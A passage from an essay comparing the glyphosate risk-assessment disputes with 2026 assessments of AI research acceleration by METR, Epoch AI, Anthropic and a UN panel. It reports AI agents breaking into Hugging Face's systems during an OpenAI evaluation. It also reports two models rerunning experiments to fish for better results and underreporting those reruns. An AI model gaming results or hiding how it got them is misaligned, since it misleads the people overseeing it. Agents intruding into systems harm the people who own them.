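
The EU then passed Regulation 2019/1381, which made disclosure routine. For applications submitted from 27 March 2021, EFSA must publish the supporting studies early in a review, apart from confidential details. Companies must also register studies before they begin, which makes it harder to drop a study with an unwelcome result. The European Commission can order additional studies to check disputed findings.

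The glyphosate manufacturers applied for renewal in 2019, so the new law did not govern the review that ended in 2023. They still put a public version of their file online. Four countries, rather than Germany alone, wrote the draft, and outsiders could comment on it.

EFSA was still slow to publish in 2023. It announced its main findings on 6 July, but released its full conclusion on 26 July, the peer-review report on 25 August and the final assessment on 13 September, according to a letter it sent to a campaign group. That left about a month to check the 11,000-page assessment before governments first voted.

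The verdict stayed the same, which isn't surprising because the dispute was by then mostly about interpretation. The reforms also didn't change who supplied most of the studies. In 2017 the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament had demanded assessments based on "fully independent and public studies". The law made the studies more public, but the manufacturers still supplied more than 1,500 of them for the 2023 review (Cozier, 2023, *Glyphosate renewal*).

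## The same sources of disagreement in AI risk assessment

Several bodies now judge the risks of AI from overlapping evidence, and their findings can seem to conflict as sharply as IARC's and EFSA's. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an experiment by the research group Epoch AI and concluded that AI was "far from automating AI R&D". A month later METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that models from Anthropic, a leading developer, were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping to build them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish. The two findings differ for reasons that also divided the glyphosate agencies, but they are mostly compatible.

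### Who assesses AI risk

Two international groups make the broadest assessments. One, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on general-purpose AI for the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 and which Bengio co-chairs. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covered seven areas, including the economy, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

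Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test particular models, as do METR and Epoch AI. METR also reviews developers' claims about their own products. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, it judged whether Anthropic had given enough information and reasoned rigorously.

| Assessor | Main question | Main evidence | How it states confidence |
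|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | What does research show about AI's abilities and risks? | Published research | Ordinary words |
| UN panel | The same, plus AI's benefits and social effects | Published research and incidents | Ordinary words |
| Government institutes | What can this model do? | Their own tests | Varies from test to test |
| METR | How capable are models, and are developers' risk claims sound? | Its own tests and developers' internal data | Numerical ranges and written judgements |
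| Anthropic | Could its models contribute to a catastrophe? | Internal tests, staff surveys and usage data | Levels such as "very low" and "low" |

These bodies have no shared scale, so a reader can't tell what the UN panel would call a risk that Anthropic calls "low". In September 2026 the panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. This brief covers an incident that summer, when AI agents (models that act by themselves, using software tools) broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat uncertainty about one as evidence of safety either. EPA failed to make that distinction when it called glyphosate "Not Likely" to cause cancer while leaving the question of lymphoma open.

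The assessors are less independent than the table suggests. The UN panel reported that the complexity of tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). That figure probably comes at least partly from METR's tests. METR also works with Britain's institute, advises the European AI Office and gets free use of models from companies it studies. If several bodies repeat one measurement, their agreement adds little evidence, as when successive European opinions relied on the same glyphosate studies.

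The UN's AI panel has already faced accusations of bias. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. As in the glyphosate dispute, the important question is whether the ties changed the findings.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, models could advance faster than the safeguards meant for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' abilities improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution,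 rather than something like extra computing power, explains the acceleration.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research "significantly faster", though by less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had begun to score too well on its best tests for the results to be very informative (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

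*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR also read, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A cut-off can make a tiny difference look important, as it did when regulators discounted four mouse cancers because their p-value was 0.059, just above the cut-off of 0.05.

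METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, but did not ask to try the models.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. Most of METR's team settled on about twice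 the old rate, but METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The comparison period matters here, as the undosed animals did in the mouse studies. In one of those studies, the rise in lymphoma looked steep partly because the undosed group had unusually few cases. Similarly, if Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, the later rise will look too steep. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons from METR. The earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's models, or those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

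METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. By the simplest arithmetic, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to 1.8, and other changes would have supplied the rest. Whether that meets a threshold of two depends on how strictly Anthropic interprets "plausibly attributable".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so publishing all of it might not have ended the argument.

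### Agreeing on the verdict but not the evidence

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August statements in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the company had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

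In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the assessment team, thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing dated 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models, whereas Cotra relied on METR's estimate of progress already made.

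In February 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view on other evidence, including its own tests. EPA's outside panel likewise judged the agency's conclusion separately from the argument for it.

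### Twelve times, eight times or twice

Part of the confusion comes from people measuring different things. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast.

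Cotra shows how such figures could fit together. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. To double progress without adding computing power any faster, better methods must supply 1.5 units instead of 0.5, which means finding them three times as fast. Now suppose discoveries depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

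rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power).

Tripling the rate with the same computing power then takes nine (3²) times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

That is close to what the staff reported, but the match is weak evidence because the polls were crude and the model's assumptions are loose. Still, a researcher can feel 12 times faster at a company that is progressing only twice as fast.

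METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools and asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced, because using AI can lead people to do extra tasks that aren't worth doing. Kwa, a METR researcher, used the code figure to estimate how much AI speeds up research as a whole, but others at METR disagreed with the result. Code output, like DNA strand breaks in the glyphosate studies, is easy to detect but several steps away from the outcome people care about.

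### Epoch AI's test

Owen and Bye describe a more direct test. Epoch AI chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI then asked two models that had never seen the paper to invent something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, apparently by copying older methods. But its method also slowed training, and in a fair comparison it achieved only 15 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

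Both models also made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical experiments, so a lucky run could make a useless method look effective. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), and its write-up barely mentioned them. The argument about dozens of tumour types in one mouse study involves the same statistical problem, which is that running more tests makes a positive result by chance more likely.

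The test is also weak because Epoch AI compared the models with only one human success, which was good enough to publish. Many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, and nobody writes them up. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same problem and the same computing time. Missing negative results similarly distorted the published evidence on glyphosate and DNA damage.

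### Why the two results differ

| Source of difference | METR | Epoch AI | Glyphosate counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | Used internal scores and interviews, and could publish few of them | Ran its own experiment | EU reviewers read full company studies that IARC could not use |
| Choice of test | Many well-specified tasks | One open-ended research problem | Companies mostly tested bacteria, while academics mostly looked for broken DNA |
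| Object tested | People and AI working together, with unreleased models | Models working alone | Farmers used whole products, while the main feeding studies tested pure glyphosate |
| Question asked | Are models improving faster? | Can AI make a discovery by itself? | Hazard or risk |

Most of the gap comes from differences in the question asked and the object studied. I see no contradiction, because a company can double its pace with assistants that could not run a research project alone. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. People working this way can still choose the ideas and catch a misleading result. When Epoch AI removed the people, the quality of the work collapsed.

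Confidential data matter more to how far outsiders can trust METR's answer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a sceptic looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to maintain. The hidden glyphosate studies were mostly reassuring, while Anthropic's hidden results were alarming, so being suspicious of secret evidence in general doesn't help anyone predict whether it will be reassuring or alarming.

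There is still a real disagreement over which test to use. METR's main public estimate covers well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how far gains on those carry over to open-ended work. Epoch AI has some evidence that they carry over poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Two of the six lead the index on which Anthropic based its own index. But a model can miss that standard and still be improving quickly, so Hong's result limits what can be concluded from METR's estimate but doesn't refute it.

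### Models, agents and demanding tests

A bare model resembles pure glyphosate, and an agent with tools, internet access and instructions resembles a formulation. Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present in the Hugging Face incident. Testing a model alone reveals little about the environment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thought the most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which no test of the model would have shown. Its more serious concern was that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, which is partly a finding about the model. An assessor who has tested only the model or only the agent should say so in the verdict, as EPA eventually had to do for glyphosate and its products.

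Evaluators also put models under unusual pressure, much as toxicologists give mice huge doses. A sceptic could object that neither model could do the task Epoch AI set, and that a model might report honestly on work within its abilities. An evaluator can check whether a test allowed the model an acceptable response, just as a toxicologist can check whether a dose poisoned the mice. Epoch AI's test did, because a model could have reported that its method had failed. The pressure was also fairly realistic, since companies want AI to work on problems nobody has solved.

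The difference between hazard and risk explains more here than it did for IARC and EFSA. METR stated that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe and that they may have crossed a warning threshold. The two statements are consistent because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. A journalist who reported only one of these statements would mislead readers, as headline writers did when they dropped EPA's condition about doses.

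### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

An AI model may be obsolete before anyone has finished assessing it, whereas glyphosate is the same molecule it was in 1974, so even a 17-year study of it still applies. Understanding AI notes that METR's estimate of the length of task a leading model could complete doubled between two models released two months apart. At the UN panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the complexity of tasks AI can do would have grown by roughly 30 to 55 per cent during METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. At the same rate, it would grow by a factor of between 24 and 256 over 32 months, the time between IARC's meeting and the publication of the long-delayed results on glyphosate and farmers in November 2017.

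Models can also learn the answers to a test from published results, which lab mice can't do. New models came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, and they had probably been exposed to the paper they were supposed to match. They scored better but still fell short, and the test no longer measured invention.

The glyphosate agencies could compare five mouse studies with similar designs, but AI risk assessment has few standard protocols, and its existing tests become too easy as models improve. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. In proportion, that interval is slightly wider than the one for the Swedish lymphoma result, which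 was nearly uninformative by itself. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Glyphosate manufacturers also supplied most of the studies of their own product, but EU law required them to submit a full dossier to the regulator, whereas Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR. Rival manufacturers repeated one another's tests of glyphosate, while each AI company has a different product.

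Disclosure can be dangerous in AI. Publishing what made Anthropic faster could make its rivals faster too, a risk that doesn't arise from publishing tumour counts from a rat study. Withholding these details also suits Anthropic's business. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details were also commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially sensitive.

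Finally, IARC and EFSA could wait for better evidence about farmers. According to Xinhua, the UN panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That is a reason to let a threshold depend on expected progress, as Anthropic's does. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and the agencies assessing glyphosate didn't have to predict how future versions of it would behave.

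### What might help

A *shared register of evidence* would list every evaluation when it began, with the model version, tools, computing power and date, and later record whether the result was made public. This would make missing results visible without revealing how developers train their models. The EU now requires pesticide companies to register studies in advance for similar reasons. METR's table of redacted evidence is a small step toward such a register. A register would do less to resolve disagreements about interpretation, which kept the glyphosate dispute going after the companies' studies became public.

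*Common grades* would not produce agreement either. IARC and the EU defined "limited" and "sufficient" evidence in nearly the same way and still disagreed. But the shared definitions let outsiders see that the grade given to the animal evidence mattered most. Outsiders can't trace disagreements this way when AI assessments use terms like "low", "significantly faster" and "around twice". AI assessors could begin by grading the strength of the evidence that a model can do something dangerous separately from how likely it is to do so where people use it.

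I would put more effort into joint statements about why verdicts differ. EU food law already requires EFSA to resolve scientific disagreements with other EU bodies or publish a joint document on the contested points. The rule did not apply to IARC because it is not an EU body. METR and Epoch AI could write such a document in a few pages. Epoch AI could predict how the models METR assessed would score on its research test, and METR could say what score would make it lower its estimate. They would then learn something about their disagreement from the next experiment.

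*Embedded evaluators* can find things no outsider could, such as the date when Anthropic's staff began using a model that the company never released. But readers must then rely on the evaluators' judgement, "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Evaluators can also have a reason to be tactful, because a company may not invite a harsh one back. Redactions are not always this heavy. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and said that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

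A second team with the same access would help more than a longer report from the first, because it would show how much the conclusion depended on who made the judgment. Governments could also compel disclosure. Litigation brought Monsanto's emails to light, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Assessors could standardise too much. If they agreed on one register, one scale and one joint verdict, they might all make the same mistake. In the glyphosate dispute, rivals found each other's errors. After IARC's verdict, Germany's institute rechecked the companies' data and acknowledged significant tumour increases it had missed, and critics of IARC showed that one of its two mouse results depended on an unreliable approximation. Similarly, METR found the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report.

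That is a good argument for keeping several assessors. It also fits well with common definitions and shared data, since assessors find each other's mistakes fastest when they can check the same numbers. But it gives little support to the present arrangement, in which METR can contradict Anthropic but nobody else can check whether METR is right.
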